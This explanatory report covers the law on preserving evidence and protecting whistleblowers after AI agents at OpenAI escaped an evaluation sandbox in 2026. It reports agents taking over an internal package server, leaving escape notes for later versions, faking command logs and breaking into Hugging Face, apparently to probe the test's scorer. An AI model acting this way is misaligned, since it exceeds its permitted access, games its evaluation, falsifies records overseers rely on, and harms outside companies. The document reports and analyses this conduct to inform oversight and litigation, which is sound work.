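# Preserving evidence and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies after a safety incident

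## The July 2026 incident and the two demands that followed

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 US states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a break-in that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out in July (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line to work through a task without a person approving each step. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and demanded that it not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

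That letter involves two bodies of law. Rules on evidence require a company to keep documents and data once it can expect a lawsuit or an official investigation. Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from firing or otherwise punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. Both are older than the AI industry and are sometimes hard to apply to it, because much of an AI developer's evidence consists of enormous quantities of machine-written logs, and a test can be dangerous without breaking any law.

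### From the first escape to OpenAI's admission

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and could fetch software only through an internal package server called Artifactory. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described how agents had been using Artifactory to escape the sandbox since well before July.

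Agents first reached the open internet through the server on 26 May. At about the same time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing one another notes through Artifactory, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Another alert came on 5 July, after agent traffic brought the server down, and responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

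A day later, agents had found a new way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI's investigators did not find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere until after a further alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) made the admission public on 21 July, describing an "unprecedented cyber incident".

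An independent researcher found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May, according to a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that this led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI's report described.

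OpenAI also let three outsiders spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

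The attorneys general did not have either August report. They worked from press accounts and OpenAI's early statements, and some of what they wrote needs correcting. They describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key, as OpenAI had on 21 July. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had their answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of data that count as proof of a successful attack. Their reasoning text shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's August report still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions.

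METR's version explains more, since agents that could already produce the flags had little use for stolen ones. But it is tentative, because the three researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. The disagreement affects what evidence to keep. If the agents were after the scorer, then its code and the instructions given to the agents are evidence of what set off the attack. US Representative Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI on 2 September that both August reports describe the task prompt and the scoring incentives without releasing them.

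The attorneys general also state that OpenAI did not know of the escape while the attack went on. OpenAI's timeline supports this for the days of the attack itself, but it also shows that a team noticed disallowed internet access more than six weeks earlier, which is worse for the company than what the letter alleges. The letter's list of records to keep refers to a "pre-release model", but OpenAI had corrected that label six days before, explaining that the model was a research prototype it never meant to release. An employee who searched the files for a pre-release model might look in the wrong place. The letter also includes a claim from press sources that earlier tests ran with monitoring systems disconnected. Casar wrote that, as of 2 September, no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied it.

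### What the attorneys general asked for

Five of the signatories represent Midwestern states (Iowa, Indiana, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska), six represent Southern states (Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas), and the other four represent Idaho, Montana, Utah and Pennsylvania. All 15 are Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, which also describes such a letter as the standard first step before litigation. The signatories write that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including the consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes that many of them enforce.

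Their letter is a preservation demand: it tells a company to keep stated records and does not by itself require handing them over. It lists 11 categories of material, here in shortened form:

1. the July intrusion, including any other accounts or services the agents used
2. OpenAI's discovery or awareness of the intrusion
3. the "pre-release model"
4. internal reviews, investigations and public statements about the intrusion
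5. cases in which models used publicly exposed credentials on other services
6. current and past tests that prompt models to attempt advanced exploits, ExploitGym among them
7. earlier incidents of unauthorised access by any OpenAI model or agent
8. notes that an agent left for later versions of itself, including instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI's response to them
9. policies, practices and oversight meant to keep evaluations safe
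10. concerns, complaints or recommendations about further safeguards for testing, such as more human monitoring
11. OpenAI personnel involved in any of these matters, or with knowledge of them

Every item on the list begins with "all materials relating in any way", and the attorneys general present the items only as examples. They set no starting date, so the letter covers the events of May, which METR could not examine because OpenAI had limited its investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July.

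The demand is based on the preservation duty, the legal obligation to keep evidence that may matter to a present or expected lawsuit or investigation. Companies constantly delete data, mostly automatically, so complying requires a litigation hold, an internal instruction that suspends deletion and tells named people what to keep. Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that the company should have preserved. The attorneys general warn that a failure to act immediately "could result in spoliation sanctions", meaning penalties from a court, if a lawsuit followed.

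Time was already short, because in the first days of its response OpenAI had wiped and reinstalled machines it knew the agents had compromised and had started rebuilding the whole cluster. Such work is sensible for security, but it can overwrite traces an investigator would want.

California had not signed, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

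To make a company produce its records, an official needs a legally enforceable order, such as a subpoena for documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and members of Congress have also sent letters to OpenAI.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to immediately stop all internal tests that prompt models towards advanced exploits until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way. OpenAI says it had blocked one such benchmark, ExploitGym, on 20 July, two weeks earlier, but the request covers all tests of this kind.

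The attorneys general "ask" for preservation and for a halt to the tests, but "demand" that nobody at OpenAI face adverse action for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "any unlawful or harmful activities". The difference seems to matter little, because the verbs vary elsewhere. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), a press release from the same day, the coalition "asks" for both preservation and employee protection. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, it "demands" preservation and "calls on" the company to protect employees.

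By using the word "harmful", the 15 attorneys general may have asked OpenAI for more than the law requires. A protected disclosure is a report that a whistleblower law shields because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other adverse action that an employer takes because of such a report. The statute may not cover an employee's warning about a test that is harmful but lawful, and the attorneys general's letter does not extend the statute's coverage.

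### Why evidence and staff belong together

A litigation hold works only if the people who write it know what records exist. In an AI laboratory, much of that knowledge sits with engineers and researchers, who know which system logged a given test or which chat channel the on-call team used on the night of an alert. METR's visit to OpenAI shows how much outsiders depend on these employees. METR's researchers had planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice, the last time to give them a more comprehensive set of transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete. They write that a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing from their data.

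The records that do exist may be misleading. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent successfully faked the record of a command, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but only someone who knows the logging system could confirm that.

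Staff are also a source of evidence, because some of them may have given warning. Eight weeks after the letter, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in The New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no new security protocols followed. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees remain anonymous.

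Those emails match category 10 almost exactly. In a lawsuit, they would be evidence of what OpenAI's leadership knew and when, which is often harder to establish than what a machine did. Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the newspaper's headline would be "Exhibit One" in any suit over harm from the agents. The emails themselves, with their dates and the replies, would be better evidence if OpenAI still has them.

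Category 11 concerns the people, and there is already a dispute about them. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information in breach of clear policies, and has not linked the dismissals to METR or the incident.

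All three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email account, and that she had asked its IT department to remove that access. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual", which OpenAI denies. None of this establishes retaliation in the legal sense. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, and it is far from obvious that talking to an invited outside evaluator as part of one's job counts as a protected disclosure.

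The dismissals can still affect the evidence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of their case has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Later that month, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If employees are afraid to speak, investigators could miss the important files even if OpenAI kept them all, because nobody would tell them where to look.

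Protecting whistleblowers also depends on preserving evidence. An employee who claims retaliation has to show that she gave a warning, that her superiors knew about it, and that they acted against her because of it. The employer usually holds most of the proof, in the same mailboxes and chat logs that a litigation hold is supposed to cover.

### An engineer's warning

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. An engineer at a US AI developer maintains the machines her company uses to test its models. In June 2026 she notices that the package server in one test environment forwards requests to outside addresses when it should refuse them, and she concludes that an agent under test might reach the internet. She writes to her manager and the security team, suggesting that they pause the tests until someone has checked. She has no proof that any agent has reached the internet, and as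 far as she knows, nobody has broken a law or been harmed.

The tests continue. In July agents escape and break into another company, and in August a preservation demand arrives. Her message and any reply to it are now evidence. She also remembers two colleagues discussing her warning in a chat that she knows is automatically deleted after 30 days.

Her legal protection now depends on the state or country she works in, the confidentiality agreement she signed, whether she takes copies of the logs home, whether she goes to a regulator or a reporter, and what her manager writes in her next performance review.

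## When the duty to preserve begins and which demands bind

The engineer's two colleagues discussed her warning in a chat that deletes messages after 30 days. Their employer does not have to stop the deletion until its duty to preserve evidence begins. In the United States, that duty can begin well before any official writes a letter, but it often begins later than an engineer who foresaw the danger would expect.

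### Reasonable anticipation of litigation

US courts developed the duty case by case. A company must start keeping relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, even if nobody has sued or threatened to. The leading case is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, accused the bank of sex discrimination and retaliation. She filed a charge with the federal employment agency in August 2001. In 2003, Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the bank's duty had begun in April 2001, because by then almost everyone who worked with Zubulake thought she might sue. Colleagues were marking emails about her as privileged even though no lawyer was on them, and her manager later admitted he had feared a lawsuit at the time.

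Scheindlin also wrote that the whole firm does not normally have to start preserving evidence just because one or two employees think a colleague may sue. This limit matters in AI companies, where staff voice many worries. The engineer's warning in June would probably not start her employer's duty, because she foresaw an accident and nobody yet had a claim to bring.

The test for when the duty begins is objective. In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court asked whether a reasonable party in the same circumstances would have foreseen a lawsuit. The court held that the suit need not be imminent, but that a distant possibility is not enough. Rambus, a designer of memory chips, had shredded documents on "shred days" while it planned patent suits, and the court upheld the finding that it had destroyed evidence it should have kept.

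California is suing OpenAI in state court, where the test for this duty is worded a little more strictly. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that the duty to preserve begins when litigation is probable or likely to arise from an event, not when it is merely possible. Even under this test, the school district already had a duty when it let a camera system erase video connected with an alleged sexual assault on a pupil, though no one had yet filed a claim.

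### How much a company must keep

The duty covers records relevant to the expected dispute, especially those of the likely main witnesses. Scheindlin stressed that a company need not keep every email and backup tape. The federal rule on lost electronic data requires only "reasonable steps", and under its official notes judges should consider cost and the company's resources, a principle lawyers call proportionality.

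The attorneys general cannot expand the duty to preserve by sending a letter, however broad its 11 categories are. OpenAI could keep less than the letter demands and argue later that the demand was disproportionate, but a judge might disagree after the files are gone. That argument is also weaker against a demand to keep records than against a demand to hand them over, because a company that only stores files does not have to read them or remove private details.

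OpenAI has already lost one argument about proportionality, in a copyright case that news publishers brought against it. Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The publishers had requested 1.4 billion, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and Wang rejected OpenAI's privacy and proportionality objections as well as its offer to run the searches itself. An order for under 2% of the logs is little evidence of whether a court would order all of them. Still, the ruling makes it hard to argue that AI logs are too numerous to hand over, and transcripts of agents that took part in a break-in are more clearly relevant than randomly sampled user chats.

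### What a letter can change

Some letters are too vague to start the duty. In *Cache La Poudre Feeds v. Land O'Lakes* (2007), Cache La Poudre's lawyer wrote letters complaining about a trademark. He did not threaten to sue or ask Land O'Lakes to preserve evidence, and he hinted that the two sides could settle. A federal court in Colorado held that the letters were too equivocal to oblige Land O'Lakes to start preserving evidence.

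The letter of 3 August to OpenAI includes everything that the Colorado lawyer left out. The attorneys general list records, warn of sanctions, and state that they "intend to take decisive action" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The mild verb "ask" doesn't matter, because the duty to preserve depends on what OpenAI learned from the letter. From that day, the company could no longer plausibly claim that it had not foreseen a lawsuit or had not known which records would matter.

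A letter of this kind sets the latest date on which the duty can have begun, though a plaintiff can still argue for an earlier one. The letter can also help those who did not sign it. California did not sign, for example, but its lawyers could use the letter as evidence of what OpenAI expected in August.

### Six kinds of demand

Officials have sent OpenAI several kinds of demand since June. The press often calls any compulsory request a subpoena, including a civil investigative demand, which an agency uses to require documents or answers before any lawsuit. The table shows how each kind usually works, though details differ between states and committees.

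| Instrument | Legal force | Who can enforce it | How the company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general's letter | None of its own, but it gives notice | Nobody | Decline |
| State subpoena | Compulsory, usually without a penalty until a court orders compliance | The attorney general, through a court | Negotiate, or ask a court to quash or narrow it |
| Civil investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Compulsory, without a penalty until a court orders compliance | The FTC, through a federal court | Petition the FTC within 20 days at most, then contest enforcement in court |
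| Letter from a member of Congress | None of its own, but it gives notice | Nobody | Decline |
| Congressional committee subpoena | Compulsory | The House or Senate, by a contempt referral or a civil suit | Negotiate, or refuse and defend the refusal |
| Court order | Binding at once | The court, through its contempt power | Seek reconsideration, a stay or an appeal, and obey in the meantime |

State subpoenas and civil investigative demands are compulsory, but the official who issues one cannot fine a company for ignoring it. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to block a subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general, holding that Google's challenge came too early because the company faced no penalty until he went to court. Agencies that go to court usually win. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that a federal agency need only show that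 the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

Committee subpoenas are harder to challenge in advance. The Constitution protects legislators from most lawsuits over their official work, and the Supreme Court relied on that protection in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) when it refused to block a committee subpoena. A company usually has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena.

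Court orders give companies the least discretion. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider her order on the 20 million conversations, but she declined to suspend it in the meantime, and a more senior judge upheld it in January 2026.

### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama was one of the 15 states behind the August letter, and 17 days later it issued a compulsory demand of its own. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, dated 20 August, orders OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 14 September. Many of the requests repeat the letter's categories almost word for word, but Alabama also wants a list of every network, account and device involved in the intrusion, documents showing what losses anyone suffered, and the names of staff who had raised safety concerns.

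The instructions cover records that OpenAI may no longer have. Under instruction 10, it must not destroy or lose anything relevant, and must notify the attorney general immediately if it does. For any document that no longer exists, instruction 6 requires it to name the people responsible for the destruction and give the date, manner and reason. A company whose chat system had deleted messages automatically would have to explain that in writing.

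Under Instruction 8, OpenAI may withhold privileged documents, mainly confidential exchanges with lawyers, but it must keep them unaltered in their original format and list them with their dates and authors. Whoever compiles the response must also swear that nobody has concealed, falsified or altered any of the company's records.

Alabama relies on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. OpenAI could object that an internal test involved no sale to anyone in Alabama. That might be a good defence to a lawsuit but a weaker reason to refuse documents, because investigators can say they need the documents to find out whether consumers were misled. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the September deadline or whether Alabama has gone to court.

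### The other state investigations and the FTC

OpenAI was already under a multistate subpoena when the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served it on 12 June for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subpoena covers advertising, consumer and health data, ways of keeping users engaged, the treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI told reporters it was cooperating, according to *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), which doesn't give the number of states.

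Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Oregon sued for $2 billion on 17 November (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). These suits may have grown out of the June subpoena, but nobody has publicly confirmed a link. Because they concern the chatbot and not the agents, OpenAI must keep a largely different set of records for them.

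California has gone furthest in investigating the Hugging Face incident. Its attorney general announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the subpoena as part of a "broader inquiry" into the company's cybersecurity incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

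About six weeks later, California sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* objects to OpenAI's response, which it describes as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records, because it can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce them.

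The FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A senior official confirmed an industry-wide probe on 30 September, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the demands, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency plans to send demands to third parties later. The same article suggests that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, which looks like a mistake, because the FTC can require testimony but its own investigators hear it.

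### Congress before and after January 2027

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide them. It pointed him instead to a conference talk, a blog post, the outside investigators' reports, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. In a footnote, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but Casar complained that the company would not describe or count them. He called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. The deadline was not legally binding, because an individual member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

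Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was better placed because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In a 9 September letter reported by Reuters, he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. He objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). But his letter was only a request. The subcommittee held a hearing the day before the deadline, and the senators ended it without agreeing on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either man in full.

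Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will chair the committees and hold most of the power to issue subpoenas. Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Casar will be in the majority, but he will still need a committee or its chair to issue a subpoena. Neither man's letter will become a subpoena when control changes, so a new chair who wants the logs will have to issue one.

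A subpoena looks more likely than before. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked after the election that Congress would need "new forests" for all its subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to examine. It is less certain who would issue the subpoena. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them.

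In the elections, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three of the 15 states that signed the August letter. Iowa led the coalition. The new attorneys general may be more or less interested in the case, but OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence remains either way, because other states and private parties can still sue over the same events.

### Records the law requires without a demand

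Some laws require AI developers to keep records even if nobody expects a lawsuit. These laws are narrower than the common-law duty, and none would reliably have preserved the agents' transcripts.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish safety documents. Developers may redact passages, for example to protect trade secrets, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. A company needs good records to write such a report, but the law sets no period for keeping raw logs.

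New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the July incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterward. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53, and the only retention rule left appears to be a five-year one for redacted information. That was a loss for investigators, who want OpenAI's test records.

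The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation up to date. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, agree to keep each model's documentation, including older versions, for ten years after the model goes on the EU market. They also agree to keep records about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, the act itself will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months.

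The ten-year period might never begin for the research prototype, the most important model in this case, because it starts only when a model reaches the market. The five-year rule for serious incidents fits better, though OpenAI could dispute whether the intrusion meets the code's definition of one.

A company that breaks one of these rules does not automatically breach its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The official notes to the federal rule on lost data warn judges not to assume that it does, because a retention law may serve different purposes. A plaintiff could still use the violation as evidence that the company was careless with its records.

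### When OpenAI's duty began

No court has ruled on when OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence of the intrusion began. The start date determines which deletions OpenAI has to justify, but it does not limit the duty to evidence of later events. A duty that began in July also covers any relevant email from May that still existed then.

The duty could have begun as early as 26 May, when agents first reached the open internet. A team at OpenAI noticed disallowed access at about the same time, and a plaintiff would argue that the company then knew its containment had failed. But OpenAI apparently knew of no victim, and a few engineers who notice odd traffic are in much the same position as the one or two employees in Scheindlin's example. The multistate subpoena of 12 June is also weak evidence that the duty had begun, because the litigation OpenAI certainly expected from that day was about ChatGPT's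 effect on its users.

On 27 June, responders found agents passing one another notes through the package server, and the on-call staff let the run continue. Whether the duty to preserve began that day depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, not on how the staff reacted. The activity they had found was inside OpenAI's own network, and companies do not usually expect to be sued over that.

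The early date that best supports a plaintiff's claim that the duty to preserve had begun is 5 July. Agents had taken administrator control of the server, and OpenAI kept its storage when taking it offline, which suggests someone saw the storage's value as evidence. A cautious lawyer might have ordered a legal hold that day. But security teams keep such data to find out what went wrong, and OpenAI could say it had still seen no harm to anyone outside the company. Under California's test, a lawsuit was possible at this point but hardly probable.

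The attack of 11 to 13 July made Hugging Face an obvious claimant. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack, and California's lawyers reply that it ignored or missed the signs. Their argument could persuade a judge that OpenAI was negligent, but it is a weaker reason to move the preservation date, because the test in *Micron* is what a reasonable party would have foreseen in the same circumstances, which include what the company knew. The argument would be much stronger if emails showed that managers suspected an outside intrusion and chose not to investigate.

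When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had reason to think about litigation only as a possible victim. Any duty to preserve evidence at that point might have covered records of its own Hugging Face account, but not clearly the agents' records, because OpenAI had not yet connected the agents with the attack.

By 20 July OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own systems and told Hugging Face. It knew who had been harmed and that its systems were probably the cause, and the intrusion was already public. Hugging Face was not the only possible plaintiff, because the agents had also used other companies' services, and a state could act whatever Hugging Face decided. That weakens any argument from OpenAI that Hugging Face was cooperating and might never sue. 20 July is therefore the most convincing date for the start of the duty to preserve, under both the California and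 federal tests. The public admission on 21 July adds little, except that more potential plaintiffs then knew whom to blame.

Dating the duty from 3 August would suit OpenAI better, because it could then treat everything lost in July as routine. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI could already have worked out almost everything the attorneys general told it about the risk of a lawsuit. In his letter of 10 August, Casar made clear that the logs mattered, but he did not threaten to sue.

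The last possible start dates for the duty come from Alabama's subpoena, which is dated 20 August and which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August. The common law has never required a compulsory demand to trigger the duty, and in *Zubulake* the duty began four months before the trader filed anything. If a compulsory demand were required, the duty might have begun with this subpoena. The subpoena added a separate duty to Alabama, with its own instructions.

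A list of the documents OpenAI's lawyers withhold may be better evidence of when the duty began. US law lets a company withhold documents that it prepared because it expected litigation, but a company that claims this protection for a memo is admitting that it expected a lawsuit when it wrote the memo. In *Sanofi-Aventis v. Glenmark* (2010), a federal court in New Jersey used a drug maker's list of withheld documents to decide when its duty to preserve evidence began. Alabama's instruction 8 asks OpenAI for such a list. If it included a document from 6 July, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its duty began on 20 July.

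Two weeks could determine what evidence survives. OpenAI wiped some of the compromised machines in the first days of its response. If the duty began on 20 July, OpenAI has to show that it first copied what mattered, or that wiping them was reasonable. The date matters even more for chats. Suppose the on-call team had used a chat that deletes messages after 30 days, like the one in the invented case. Their messages of 27 June would have disappeared on 27 July, so a hold on 20 July would have saved them, but one on 3 August would have come a week too late.

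## Keeping the evidence inside an AI laboratory

A hold on 20 July would have saved the on-call team's chats only if somebody had remembered to include the chat system that day. US courts largely let companies decide what form a litigation hold takes. But in a 2004 ruling in the *Zubulake* case, Judge Scheindlin held that after sending a notice, a company's lawyers must also speak to the main witnesses, repeat the instruction to preserve evidence and check that people follow it. Lawyers developed the usual procedure for email and office files, but many of an AI laboratory's most important records are in systems that routinely delete or overwrite data.

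### The steps of a hold

The lawyers first define which events, dates and kinds of record the hold covers. For OpenAI, the 11 categories in the Iowa Attorney General's letter are a usable first draft, but they don't include dates. OpenAI's timeline suggests a start date of 20 April 2026, when an agent wrote the first known file to the package server, Artifactory. A hold limited to July would miss more than two months of earlier activity.

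Using a keyword search to decide which records to keep is risky, as METR's visit to OpenAI showed. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 agent transcripts, which record an agent's prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results. It had picked them by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search, for any transcript that mentioned the main message board, found 1,196. METR estimates that the agents in its final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI could correct the mistake only because it still had the other transcripts.

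Next, the lawyers name the custodians, who are the people and systems that hold relevant records. At OpenAI, the people would include the team that noticed disallowed internet access in May, the on-call staff of 27 June and the executives who received the employees' warnings. The systems would include Artifactory, the monitoring tool and the transcript store. Outside investigators also create records. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so the private version is better evidence.

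Engineers then have to find and suspend the scripts that delete data automatically. An email asking staff to keep records achieves little here, because a script that deletes logs every two weeks will keep running until someone stops it. In an AI laboratory, such scripts may also clear old chats, caches, containers and saved versions of models, and each script may belong to a different team.

Investigators normally collect the most fragile data first. They start with the memory of running machines, then copy temporary files and logs that will soon be overwritten, and leave ordinary documents until last. Test containers, the isolated environments in which agents run their commands, are especially fragile because they often disappear when a test ends, and a preservation hold can't recover data that no system recorded. Container resets caused some of the gaps in METR's transcripts, and an unknown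 share of the transcripts seemed to stop early.

Whoever copies evidence has to verify that the copy matches the original, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. They also record who copied, moved or opened the evidence and when. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody, and it is particularly important when the engineers collecting the evidence also built the system that failed.

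The lawyers have to remind staff about the hold, because people forget, change teams and leave. Many companies wipe a departing employee's laptop and later close the mailbox. The hold should cover the accounts and machines of the dismissed safety staff who had worked on OpenAI's investigation, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Whether employees may keep their own copies is a separate question of contract and confidentiality.

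Finally, the lawyers release the hold in writing once the company no longer expects any dispute that would require the records. This may take years for the July incident, because California's suit has just begun. In the meantime, the lawyers can release individual custodians who turn out to have nothing relevant.

### What an AI developer has to keep

The invented engineer's employer would have to apply these steps to at least eight kinds of record.

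| Record | Why it matters | How it disappears | What keeping it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | They show what the agents did and the reasoning they produced | Retention limits, container resets, runs that stop early | Little storage, but a great deal of effort to read |
| Model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | Investigators can rerun the model and look for the origin of its behaviour | Further training, routine pruning of old versions | Large files and strict security |
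| Evaluation settings and scoring rules | They show what the agents had to do and what the test rewarded | Updates that overwrite the old files | Almost nothing |
| Test containers | They hold tools, files and traces the transcript may lack | Automatic removal after the test | Moderate storage, and time to copy them |
| Monitoring alerts | They help show when the company could have known | Expiry, or tickets closed without notes | Little storage |
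| Access logs | They link an action to an account, a machine and a time | Rotation, often within days or weeks | Potentially large, because a busy cluster logs constantly |
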